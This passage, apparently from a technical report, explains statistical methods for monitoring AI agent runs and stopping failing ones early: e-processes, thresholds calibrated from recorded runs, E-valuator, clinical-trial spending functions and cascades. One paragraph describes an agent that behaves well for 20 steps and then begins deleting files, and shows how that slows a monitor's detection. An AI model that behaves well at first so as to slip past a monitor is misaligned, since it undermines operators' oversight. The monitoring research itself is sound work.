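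The likelihood ratio is the amount of money one such gambler has. In the worked example, a flag turns each dollar into $2 and a clear check turns it into 75 cents. Good runs get a flag 20% of the time, so a dollar bet on a good run becomes, on average, 0.2 × $2 + 0.8 × $0.75 = $1. Any likelihood ratio also averages 1 over good runs, because weighting each ratio by the probability of that result in a good run cancels its denominator. This leaves the probabilities for failing runs, which add up to 1.

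An e-process is any running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. "Stop at the first flag after step 10" is one, while "stop just before the score falls" is not. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, states that if E is an e-process for the hypothesis that the run is good,

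Pr(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any check | good) ≤ α.

To keep the false-stop rate to 5%, the monitor halts a run when the evidence reaches 20.

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20, or when the run ends. Because the bets are fair at best, no quitting rule can raise the gambler's average final fortune on good runs above $1. The gambler finishes with at least $20 on every good run where they reach that amount, and with at least $0 on the others. So the gambler can reach $20 on at most one good run in twenty, because a larger share would put the average above $1.

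This argument holds no matter how many checks the operator makes or when. The operator can check after every step, add checks when the agent does something odd, or let a run continue past its planned end. Zhou and colleagues rely on this freedom to audit AI systems with test cases that the auditor chooses after seeing earlier results, and sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

However, the 5% limit applies only if the operator waits for the evidence to reach at least 20 before halting. An operator who halts whenever it reaches 8 may halt up to one good run in eight.

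*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a way to use evidence that is still below the threshold when the run ends. At the last check, the monitor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects the run if the evidence is at least U/α. With α set to 5%, a run that ends with evidence of 5 would have a 25% chance of rejection. The overall false-alarm rate stays at or below α. Rejecting a run at that point saves no computing, but it could decide which finished runs go to a reviewer.

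### What the guarantee costs

The threshold of 20 is higher than Wald's 16, so the worked example now needs five flags in a row to reach it. A bigger drawback is how many checks it takes to build up evidence when the score is weak. The next table gives the minimum average number of checks for a failing run to reach 20, calculated with Wald's identity for independent checks that each flag 20% of good runs.

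| Failing runs flagged at each check | AUROC of one check | Minimum average checks to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.55 | 106 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 29 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 4 |

Repeated checks can turn a moderately good score into a reliable decision, but only if later checks add information and the run lasts long enough. On the SWE-agent runs, most of which ended within 20 turns, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' predictor took ten turns to reach a within-task AUROC of 0.60. Even if every check were independent and that accurate, the average failing run would need about 29 checks to reach a reliable decision. It would need more in practice, because the predictor's later scores reuse most of the evidence behind its earlier ones.

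A better betting strategy would not speed up detection much. Sadhuka and colleagues prove that no e-process has a higher average logarithmic growth rate in failing runs than the true likelihood ratio. The remaining ways to speed up detection are a better score, a higher α, or a rule that uses a known limit on the number of checks.

Clear checks early in a run can also delay detection later. After 20 clear checks, the ratio in the worked example is 0.003, and it takes 13 straight flags to raise it to 20, compared with five from the start of the run. This delay may be reasonable for futility, since a long promising start does make failure less likely, but it is dangerous if an agent behaves well for 20 steps and then begins deleting files. A method called CUSUM avoids the delay by discarding old evidence that the run was good.

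### What it requires of the model of good runs

Ville's inequality holds even if the assumed probabilities for failing runs are wrong, as long as those for good runs are right. A mistake about failing runs therefore makes the monitor slower to stop them but doesn't weaken the limit on false stops. If failing runs in the worked example were flagged 30% of the time instead of the assumed 40%, the false-stop rate would still be at most 5%, but failing runs would need more than 450 checks on average to reach the threshold of 20. If the monitor had correctly assumed 30%, they would need at least 106.

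The guarantee fails if good runs are flagged more often than assumed. If they get flags 25% of the time instead of 20%, a $1 bet returns $1.06 on average instead of $1. After twenty checks, the gambler's average fortune on good runs is $3.36, and the upper bound on the share of good runs halted rises to 17%. The guarantee also fails if the calculation ignores dependence between checks. When every check repeats the first, the average fortune on good runs reaches $3.45 after only four checks, so the product of the ratios is not an e-process and Ville's inequality does not apply to it.

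Even a correct model controls only the average false-stop rate over all good runs. If a tenth of an operator's good runs are on hard tasks, the monitor could halt half of those and none of the others while staying within its 5% limit. If the operator then gives the agent a larger share of hard tasks, the false-stop rate will rise even though the agent and the probe haven't changed.

Some e-processes need less than a full model of the null hypothesis. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, monitor software that follows an object through a video. At each frame they compute a quality measure M between 0 and 1, in one version from the tracker's internal signals. Their null hypothesis is that the expected quality, given everything so far, never falls below a chosen level ε. The evidence is

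Xₜ = (1 + λ₁(ε − M₁)) × … × (1 + λₜ(ε − Mₜ)),

where λ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier frames. With ε at 0.5 and λ at 1, a frame with a quality of 0.2 multiplies the evidence by 1.3, and twelve such frames in a row take it past 20.

This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it allows frames to depend on each other. But the condition on the expected quality is demanding because it has to hold after every possible history. An agent monitor built the same way would assume that in a good run the expected next score never exceeds a certain limit, whatever the earlier scores were. If high scores tend to follow high scores, the limit must be high enough to hold even during a stretch of high scores, and the monitor will then miss many failing runs. The guarantee also applies to the signal, not the outcome. In the version that uses internal signals,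 a correct alarm means that the tracker's confidence has dropped, whether or not it has lost the object.

Sadhuka and colleagues account for dependence by using the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence of scores, which they must learn from recorded runs. When they applied the randomised version of Ville's threshold to the learned ratio, false alarms exceeded the target on two of the three datasets in their main comparison. They give figures for only one of these, HotpotQA, where the false alarm rate was 41% against a target of 40%. They attribute the excess to errors in the learned ratio, and their own method sets its threshold from recorded good runs instead of using 1/α.

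## Setting the threshold from recorded runs

An operator who doesn't know how scores behave in good runs can record some good runs and set the threshold from their scores, instead of using a formula such as 1/α, which needs an accurate model of good runs. This works with any score, even if the checks depend on one another in ways nobody has modelled.

### The highest score in each run

A monitor with a single threshold halts a run if any score exceeds it, so the false-stop rate for the whole run is the share of successful runs whose highest score exceeds the threshold. To estimate this rate, the operator needs calibration runs, which are recorded runs that have known outcomes and were not used to train the probe. The operator scores the successful ones at the same checks the live monitor will use and keeps only the highest score from each.

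The six good runs in the earlier ten-run example had highest scores of 0.81, 0.79, 0.77, 0.40, 0.22 and 0.14. An operator willing to halt one good run in six can set the threshold at 0.79, provided the monitor halts only runs that score above it. The three checks in that example rejected different good runs, but the operator doesn't need to know this to set the threshold. If the checks had mostly repeated one another, the highest scores would have tended to be lower, and so would the threshold.

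Calibrating the predicted probability of success doesn't limit the false-stop rate, even if the monitor checks each run only once, as an example from Sadhuka and colleagues shows. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 runs each have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 each have a 50% chance. An operator who wants a false-stop rate of 1% might halt every run with less than a 1% chance. This rule would halt all 99,000 of the first group, including 495 that would have succeeded. In the second group, 500 would succeed, so the monitor would halt about half of all the runs that would have succeeded.

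### Allowing for an unlucky sample

Suppose an operator has 100 good calibration runs and wants to halt at most 5% of good runs in future. The obvious threshold, which five of the 100 runs exceed, may still halt more than 5% of future good runs, because a sample's highest scores vary a lot by chance. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this approach on 1,000 simulated data sets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. About half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate above 5%.

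To allow for this, let q be the score that exactly 5% of all good runs would exceed if the operator could record an unlimited number of them. Any threshold at or above q is safe. The second-highest of the 100 maxima falls below q only if at most one of the 100 runs exceeds q. Each run does so with probability 5%, so the chance of this is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.6% + 3.1% = 3.7%.

For the third-highest maximum the chance is 11.8%. An operator who wants 95% confidence in the limit therefore has to use the second-highest.

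| Threshold, from 100 good runs | Calibration runs above it | Average false-stop rate on new runs | Chance that the true rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest maximum | 0 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Second-highest | 1 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Third-highest | 2 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| Fifth-highest | 4 | 5.0% | 43.6% |
| Sixth-highest | 5 | 5.9% | 61.6% |

In general, let α be the false-stop limit and δ the accepted chance of missing it. With the n maxima sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the kth, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

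Pr(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

In the example, k is 99. The formula works for a score distribution of any shape, assuming the runs are independent draws from the same population as future runs.

This confidence reduces detection, because the second-highest maximum halts only about 2% of good runs on average when the operator would have accepted 5%. Gao applied the same rule to probes on internal states. In the three tests with enough data, thresholds set for a 5% limit produced false-alarm rates of 0% to 1.8%. More data narrows the gap between the actual rate and the limit. With 372 good requests, Gao could use the twelfth-highest maximum, which 3% of the calibration requests exceeded.

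A weaker guarantee allows a lower threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control with high probability, as above, from control in expectation, which limits only the average false-stop rate over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. Under control in expectation, the threshold can be the fifth-highest maximum from 100 runs. With 19 runs it can be the highest, because a new good run has a one in twenty chance of exceeding the maximums of all 19. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) set its thresholds this way, using 19 successful runs for each task.

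An operator draws one sample and then uses the threshold for months, so the true rate may be higher than the average over possible samples. With 19 runs, there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%.

Ruan and colleagues compared the two guarantees at a single check, with a target of keeping 95% of good runs. Averaged over 20 random splits of the data, the high-confidence version kept 96.6% to 97.7% of good runs across the three agents. The version that controls only the average kept 95.4% for one agent but 94.0% and 93.3% for the others. In theory it should reach 95% on average. The shortfall may be due to chance, because all 20 splits reuse the same 800 runs. The average-only version saved more tokens than the high-confidence version, as expected with a lower threshold.

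### How many good runs it takes

The highest maximum is the most cautious threshold the calibration runs can provide. It is too low only if none of the n runs exceeds q, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For that to be at most δ, the operator needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The table gives the minimum number of successes needed for 95% confidence and roughly how many attempts an operator would have to record to get them. It estimates the attempts for an agent that succeeds 72% of the time, like the GPT-5.6 Luna coding agent that StopLoss monitored, and for one that succeeds 22% of the time, like Ruan and colleagues' smallest model on ALFWorld's household tasks.

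| False-stop limit | Good runs needed | Attempts at 72% success | Attempts at 22% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 41 | 131 |
| 5% | 59 | 82 | 266 |
| 2% | 149 | 207 | 671 |
| 1% | 299 | 416 | 1,346 |

These numbers are minimums that depend only on α and δ, so a better probe doesn't reduce them. With 59 runs, one good run with an unusually high score sets the threshold, and the monitor may then catch very little. With 93 runs, the threshold can be set at the second-highest run maximum instead, and with 124, at the third-highest.

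With fewer runs than the minimum, no recorded score is high enough to justify the guarantee, so the monitor must not stop any run. Gao had 23 independent good runs for a web agent. Using their highest maximum score as the threshold would have carried a 31% chance of exceeding a 5% limit on false alarms, so Gao set the threshold to infinity and noted that the resulting false-alarm rate of zero was no achievement. An operator in this position can record more runs or accept a weaker guarantee. At 95% confidence, 23 good runs support a limit of about 12%, and 114 support 2.6%.

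The formula requires independent runs, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent if they tend to get similar scores. Ruan and colleagues set thresholds on a fifth of their tasks. In the crafting game, this gave them 160 runs but only 20 tasks, so the successful runs carry less information than the same number spread over different tasks. An operator can avoid the problem by drawing one attempt per task at random and keeping it only if it succeeded, but will then need far more tasks.

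The same method can limit missed stops instead. The operator takes the highest score from each recorded run that failed or was harmful, and sets the threshold low enough that nearly all of these scores exceed it. The minimum number of runs then applies to these bad runs, so a 5% limit on misses requires 59 of them. This does not limit the false-stop rate. When Schirmer and colleagues set strict limits on missed errors in mathematical solutions, false alarms became common, especially for the stronger model, which was usually right.

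### How E-valuator builds its score

The maximum scores from recorded runs can provide a threshold for any scoring method, but they don't show which method to use. A raw probe score may not account for earlier scores in the run, and the same number can mean different things at different steps. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found that their robots' uncertainty scores were often lowest at the start of a run, and they set a separate threshold for each step by adding a margin to the average score of successful runs at that step.

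Sadhuka and colleagues' E-valuator changes the score instead. It splits the calibration runs in half at random and uses the first half to fit a separate classifier for each step. The classifier for step t is a logistic regression that reads all the scores up to that step and estimates gₜ, the probability that the run will succeed. Bayes' rule then converts this estimate into a likelihood ratio:

Mₜ = (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π),

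where π is the share of runs that succeed. If 70% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this one a 35% chance, the ratio is 1.86 × 2.33, or 4.3. Because each classifier reads the whole history, it can learn that a repeated signal adds nothing, which a monitor that multiplies separate ratios cannot.

E-valuator uses the second half of the calibration runs to set the threshold because its classifiers are imperfect. With perfect classifiers, Mₜ would be an e-process, and the operator could halt at 1/α without any further data. E-valuator computes Mₜ at every step of each successful run in the second half, takes each run's maximum, and applies the order-statistic rule to those maxima. Classifier errors can make the monitor miss more failures, but they don't weaken the limit on false stops, because the threshold is based on how high the imperfect ratio rises in fresh successful runs.

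The guarantee has two layers of probability:

Pr over calibration samples (Pr(a good run's M ever exceeds the threshold) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the false-stop rate of the operator's monitor. The outer one is taken over the random draw of the calibration sample. There is a probability of at most δ that the sample gives a monitor whose false-stop rate exceeds α, possibly by a large amount, so the average rate over all samples is at most α + δ. Sadhuka and colleagues allocate 90% of a target to α and 10% to δ. For a target of 5%, α is 4.5% and δ is 0.5%, which requires at least 116 good runs in the second half of the data and about 232 in total.

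### How E-valuator performed

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions. Two of the agents used tools, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. Claude Haiku 3.5 read the tool-using agents' runs and estimated their chance of success, and a model trained to judge reasoning steps did the same for Sonnet's runs. None of these scores came from internal states, and they were mediocre, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70. Each test used 50 random splits of the runs, with 20% for calibration and the rest for evaluation.

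E-valuator kept false stops within the target on all six datasets. The table compares it with three other rules on HotpotQA, including the two that exceeded the 40% target there.

| Rule | Good runs halted | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio with the randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a threshold from run maxima | 12% | 36% |
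| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The last two rows use the same threshold rule, so the difference between them comes from the score. Sadhuka and colleagues conclude that detection is good because of the likelihood ratio. That is probably partly right, but the raw score's threshold also stayed much further below its limit, halting 12% of good runs when 40% was permitted. Tied scores may be one reason. Language models tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability, and if many good runs share the highest score, a threshold must halt either all of them or none.

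The number of steps may be another reason. Each of E-valuator's classifiers is fitted only to runs that lasted until its step, so if failing runs tend to be longer, the ratio rises with the step number regardless of the scores. The raw score doesn't have this advantage, and the comparison doesn't include a rule based on step count alone.

The savings were modest. On MATH, one of the mathematics sets, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, reducing accuracy from 57% to 49%. The rules based on raw, recalibrated or run-maximum thresholds needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. By the earlier cost rule, even if monitoring is free, saving 16% of spending while losing 14% of successes is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about 1.14 times what it costs to produce. The detailed results also use targets of 30% and 40%, far looser than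 the few percent most operators could tolerate.

Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred calibration runs were enough for good results on MATH, and that false stops stayed within the target even with 100. With 100 runs, though, only about 28 successful ones would be left for setting the threshold, too few to stop any run at targets below about 15%. At those targets, false stops would stay within the limit only because nothing was stopped, as with Gao's zero.

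Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with a single threshold on the raw score, on mathematical solutions from two models and two collections of harmful text. The simple threshold did about as well. E-valuator caught the largest number of harmful conversations in one collection, while the simple threshold caught the largest amount of harmful text in the other. The version of E-valuator that halts at 1/α exceeded its limit at the 5% and 10% targets for Mistral-7B, one of the two mathematics models, but the version that sets its threshold from run maxima did not.

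The simple threshold also raised its alarms earlier, after about half of a wrong solution, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator stops failing runs sooner. These findings may not conflict, because Schirmer and colleagues measured delay only among the runs that each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end of a run will look slower by this measure, even if it is no slower on the easy ones.

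The quality of the score mattered much more than the choice between these methods. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the model that judges reasoning steps with Mistral's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% false-alarm target fell from over 90% to around 50%.

### Which good runs the monitor halts

Like the limit from Ville's inequality, this one is an average over all good runs. If the score partly reflects difficulty, most of the false stops will be on hard tasks. The operator may value success on those tasks most, if people can do the easy ones quickly themselves.

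Gao found a similarly uneven pattern in an agent that worked in several simulated workplaces. At the 5% setting, a text monitor raised false alarms on 2 of 75 good cases, or 2.7%. Both were in the workplace built around Slack, a messaging service, where they made up 14% of the good cases. Two alarms are too few to establish a rate for Slack, but the overall figure would have hidden even a severe problem there.

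An operator can set a separate threshold for each group of tasks, using only maxima from that group. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) set the threshold for each robot task at the 90th percentile of that task's maxima. The operator has to be able to identify the group before the run begins, so tasks can be grouped by code repository but not by how hard they turn out to be.

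Setting a separate threshold for each group of tasks multiplies the number of good runs needed. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022), which uses the same order-statistic rule to classify patients by severity, applies the minimum sample size to each category whose error it limits. With a 5% limit for each of ten groups, the operator would need 59 good runs per group, or 590 in total, to have 95% confidence in each limit separately. To have 95% confidence that all ten limits hold together, the operator can divide δ by ten, which raises the requirement to 104 good runs per group. Good runs also take longest to collect for the groups that most need protection, because an agent that succeeds on 10% of hard tasks needs about 1,040 attempts to produce 104 successes.

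If an operator can't do this for every group, they can stop runs only in groups with enough data and let the others finish. Alternatively, they can keep one threshold for all groups but report false stops separately for each group during replay. This shows which groups have more false stops before the monitor goes into use, though it doesn't guarantee anything for a particular group.

The guarantee also fails if future runs come from a different population than the calibration runs. This is probably why StopLoss halted 28% of good runs on the Pro tasks with Luna, when its target was 5%. Liang and colleagues had set that threshold using the maxima of 90 successful runs from another collection of coding tasks. They made no allowance for an unlucky sample, but bad luck alone is very unlikely to explain a miss that large. Gao did make that allowance, with a 10% limit on false alarms, and the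 probe still raised them on 14 of 75 good test cases, or 18.7%. If the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

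## Dividing the error allowance among checks

A monitor with one threshold for the whole run treats a high score at step 2 the same as a high score at step 20. An operator who sets a separate threshold for each check can decide in advance how many good runs each check may halt. Clinical trial statisticians have faced this choice since the 1970s, because monitoring boards want to look at the results several times without exceeding one overall error rate.

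### Three boundaries for five looks

Before a trial begins, its statisticians fix the number of looks and the boundary the results must cross at each one. They usually express a boundary as a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing, or as a z-score, the observed difference divided by its standard error. The table gives the three best-known boundaries for stopping early for benefit, with five equally spaced looks and an overall error rate of 5%. Z-scores are in brackets.

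| Look | Data collected | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0158 (2.41) | 0.000005 (4.56) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 2 | 40% | 0.0158 (2.41) | 0.0013 (3.23) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 3 | 60% | 0.0158 (2.41) | 0.0084 (2.63) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0158 (2.41) | 0.0226 (2.28) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0158 (2.41) | 0.0413 (2.04) | 0.05 (1.96) |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, so an early result counts as much as a late one with the same z-score. This makes the final threshold stricter, and a trial that finishes with a p-value of 0.03 fails under Pocock's rule but succeeds under the other two. According to University of Washington course slides, the loss of power means that trials need more patients, and Pocock advises against his own procedure. In *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a redesign of a completed cancer trial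 needed 838 patients with Pocock-type boundaries and 702 with O'Brien-Fleming ones.

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary assumes that early results are unreliable. With R planned looks, the trial stops at look r if

|z| > C√(R/r),

as Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez (2023), in *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis*, set out. C is about 2.04 for five looks. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives an equivalent form, in which the trial stops when the average effect multiplied by the amount of data exceeds a fixed value. With a fifth of the data, the observed effect therefore has to be five times as large as one that would just be enough at the end.

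The Haybittle-Peto rule allows early stopping only for overwhelming results and leaves the final test's threshold almost unchanged. Haybittle's original 1971 version used a z-score threshold of 3 at the early looks (University of Washington slides, 2023). With the values in the table, the four early looks can add at most 0.4 percentage points to the final test's 5% error rate.

Ciolino and colleagues use a simulated trial of a useless treatment to illustrate why early checks call for caution. About 41% of the way through, one group had 45 successes and the other 29, a difference of 11 percentage points (p = 0.042). At the end of the trial, the same gap of 16 successes would be a difference of 4.5 points (p = 0.212).

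A strict early boundary can also delay a correct decision. The Brazilian stroke trial stopped at its first look with a p-value of 0.004, below its boundary of 0.0125. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary for four looks would have required about 0.00005, so the trial would have continued. The estimated odds ratio changed little after the early stop, from 2.24 to 2.28 once all 221 enrolled patients were included.

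### Letting the schedule change

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original rules need a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but boards do not always meet on schedule. In 1983 Lan and DeMets replaced the list of thresholds with a spending function α(t), which gives the total error allowed by the time a fraction t of the data is in. Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, give the usual versions:

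Linear: α(t) = αt

Pocock-type: α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien-Fleming-type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.96 for an overall error of 5%. The table shows how much of the 5% each function makes available by each of five checks.

| Data collected | Linear | Pocock-type | O'Brien-Fleming-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
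| 60% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At each look, the statistician sets the threshold so that the chance of wrongly crossing it for the first time equals the amount released since the last look. If a look planned for 50% of the data happens at 53%, the O'Brien-Fleming-type function releases 0.71% by then instead of 0.56%. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* confirms that both the number and the timing of looks can change mid-trial, provided the function was specified beforehand. But the change must not be a response to the results, because a board that brings a look forward when the treatment is close to the threshold gives itself extra chances to cross it wrongly.

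Ham and colleagues computed which thresholds would end a trial soonest, on average, if the treatment works. With three checks and at most 100 observations, the best design used 4.49 percentage points of the 5-point error allowance at the first check. It needed 38 observations on average, compared with 40 for Pocock-type spending and 50 for O'Brien-Fleming-type spending. But they assumed an effect so large that a test on all 100 observations would almost never miss it, and they did not require a minimum power. Using most of the allowance early works well when early evidence is strong, but an agent's first few steps often don't provide strong evidence.

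### Why agents need a different shape

Stopping a failing agent at step 3 saves more than stopping it at step 20, but the score at step 3 is usually less accurate. To compare two checks, an operator can work out how much each would save on failing runs if it were allowed to halt one more good run. Suppose slightly lowering the threshold at check 1 would halt one more good run and two more failing runs, each with 90% of its cost still ahead. That saves the equivalent of 1.8 failing runs. If allowing one more good run to be halted at check 3 would also halt six more failing runs, each with 60% of its cost ahead, that saves the equivalent of 3.6. The operator should move some of the allowance from check 1 to check 3, and keep doing so until the two savings are equal.

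Agents differ from clinical trials at the end of a run. A trial's last look decides whether the treatment works, so it makes sense to keep much of the allowance for it. A futility stop at an agent's last step saves nothing, yet O'Brien-Fleming-type spending over five checks would keep 43% of the allowance for that step. A better plan for most agents spends little at first, most of the allowance once the score becomes informative, and little near the end.

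At the same error rate, later checks halt fewer good runs because some have already finished. If half of the good runs finish before check 4, a threshold that halts 2% of the remaining good runs halts only 1% of all good runs.

The trial thresholds don't carry over, because they assume normally distributed results with a known correlation between looks, but an operator can still divide an allowance by using recorded runs directly. With 208 good calibration runs, a 5% false-stop limit and 95% confidence, the operator can set a single threshold at the sixth-highest of the runs' maximum scores. The operator can instead divide those six runs among several checks, for example none at check 1, two at check 2, three at check 3 and one at check 4. The threshold at check 2 is the second-highest score there. After removing those two runs, the operator sets the threshold at check 3 to the third-highest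 score among the remaining runs, and so on. The monitor halts a new run that reaches any of these thresholds. As long as the operator chooses the split before seeing the scores, the guarantee is the same as for one threshold, because at each check a new good run is equally likely to take any rank among the runs that remain.

### The cascade, step by step

Ruan and colleagues chose the split by searching for the one that saved the most tokens. They call the result a cascade because a run has to pass a series of checks.

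1. They scored every run with probes trained on other tasks, and divided the tasks into three groups: 20% for setting thresholds, 20% for choosing a policy and 60% for the final test.
2. Each of the six rounds received a retention budget, the share of good runs still in progress that its check must let through. The options were 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% and 100%, where 100% switches the check off.
3. They converted each budget into a threshold using the first group of tasks.
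4. They replayed all 6⁶, or 46,656, combinations of budgets on the second group, recording the tokens saved and the share of good runs that survived every check.
5. They kept the combinations that retained at least the target share plus a margin of two percentage points, and chose the one that saved the most. If none qualified, the monitor stopped nothing.
6. As an option, an operator can then freeze the chosen policy and certify it on fresh runs.

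Step 3 calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact lower limit on a proportion, for the share of good runs that pass, with 95% confidence. The threshold is the lowest score at which this bound is at least the budget. The same rule sets a threshold from run maxima, but here it uses the scores from one round.

Separate guarantees for each check don't give a useful guarantee for the whole run. The share of good runs that two checks halt is the sum of their separate shares minus the share that both would halt, so two checks that each pass 98% of good runs can together pass anywhere from 96% to 98%. With six such checks, the range is 88% to 98%.

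An operator could assume that no two checks ever halt the same good run and give each of six checks a sixth of the allowance. To let 95% of good runs finish, each check would then have to pass 99.2% of them, and confirming that rate takes about 360 good runs per check. Ruan and colleagues had only 160 runs, good and bad, for setting thresholds, so they instead used replay to measure how many good runs the checks halted in total.

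The small calibration set also limited the search to at most 15,625 different policies. A 99% budget needs 299 good runs, so it always switched the check off, just as a 100% budget did. A 98% budget needs 149 good runs out of the 160, so a check with that budget can rarely have operated either.

### Margin and certification

A search over thousands of policies on the same runs tends to pick one that was lucky on them. The two-point margin allows for this. Ruan and colleagues tested it on the crafting game TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, using targets from 90% to 97%. The chosen policy missed its target on the test runs in 6 to 12 of 20 random splits without the margin, depending on the target, and in 1 to 4 with it. The margin reduced token savings by about one percentage point at the 90% target and about ten at the 95% target.

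Up to a fifth of the splits fell short of the retention target even with the margin. Ruan and colleagues emphasise that average retention stayed within one standard deviation of the target in all 24 of their main tests, but an operator deploys only one policy from one split.

Certification removes this uncertainty because the policy is fixed before anyone sees the fresh runs. The number of policies in the search no longer matters, and a single Clopper-Pearson calculation gives an exact bound on the share of good runs that get through the whole cascade without being halted. For a 95% target, certification takes at least 59 good runs if the policy halts none of them, and about 340 if it halts 3%. The savings below rely on the margin alone.

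### What the cascade saved

For comparison, Ruan and colleagues ran the same search for a policy with one check, at whichever round worked best, and for a policy with the same budget at each of the six rounds. The table shows the percentage of tokens saved.

| Task and model | Uniform, 90% kept | Best single check, 90% kept | Cascade, 90% kept | Cascade, 95% kept | Cascade, 97% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
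| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.3 | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 | 31.6 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.4 | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 5.9 | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0 | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 26.4 |

The cascade did best in every comparison, but its savings fell quickly as the retention target rose. For Llama-3.2-3B on TextCraft, raising the target from 90% to 97% cut the savings by four-fifths.

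Uniform budgets did badly partly because they use up the allowance in early rounds, where the score may be weak. There was also too little calibration data to usually support a budget stricter than 95%, and six checks at 95% can easily halt too many good runs together. With several hundred good runs for calibration, a uniform 99% budget would have been possible and might have done better.

Ruan and colleagues attribute the cascade's advantage over a single check to timing, since the advantage is largest where the score takes several rounds to become informative. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the search was allowed to place the single check late. Several checks also give each failing run more chances to be caught, and problems may become detectable at different rounds in different runs.

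The cascade did much less in ALFWorld's household tasks. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it saved 19.7% of tokens at the 90% target and 10.7% at the 95% target. With Qwen3-1.7B, it saved 4.3% and 2.4%. Ruan and colleagues present these small savings as the right outcome when the signal is weak, but a shortage of successful runs explains them better. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 runs, which leaves about 21 successful runs for setting thresholds. An 85% budget needs 19 successful runs and a 90% budget needs 29, so usually only the loosest setting could operate.

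The cascade also did not reliably meet its target for keeping good runs. With the target set at 90%, the cascade for Qwen3-1.7B kept 96.0% of good runs on average, but the standard deviation across splits was 7.6 percentage points. Because no split can keep more than 100%, at least one must have kept less than 85% to produce that much spread.

### Planned checks or continuous evidence

An e-process needs no schedule of checks, but when there is one, it detects real effects less often than a method designed for that schedule. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) compares an e-process with an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary adjusted for each schedule. The simulated trials tested a treatment that raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, with up to 200 patients per group and an error limit of 2.5%. The e-process stopped a trial when its value reached 40 (1/0.025).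 The table shows how often each method detected the effect.

| Looks | Planned boundary | E-process |
|---|---|---|
| 5, equally spaced | 87.0% | 68.6% |
| 5, at random times | 86.8% | 67.9% |
| 20, equally spaced | 86.1% | 72.3% |
| 200, after every pair of patients | 10.0% | 75.0% |

With 20 looks, the e-process wrongly declared 1.2% of useless treatments effective. It left half of its allowance unused because its threshold protects against looks that never happen, including any after the trial's planned end. Its detection rate also depends on choosing the bet well, and fell from 72% with a bet of 0.31 per pair of patients to 12% with a bet of 0.10. Across other settings, the planned boundary detected more effects than the e-process, by margins ranging from about 2 percentage points for large effects to 29 for small ones, which is discouraging for agent monitors with weak scores.

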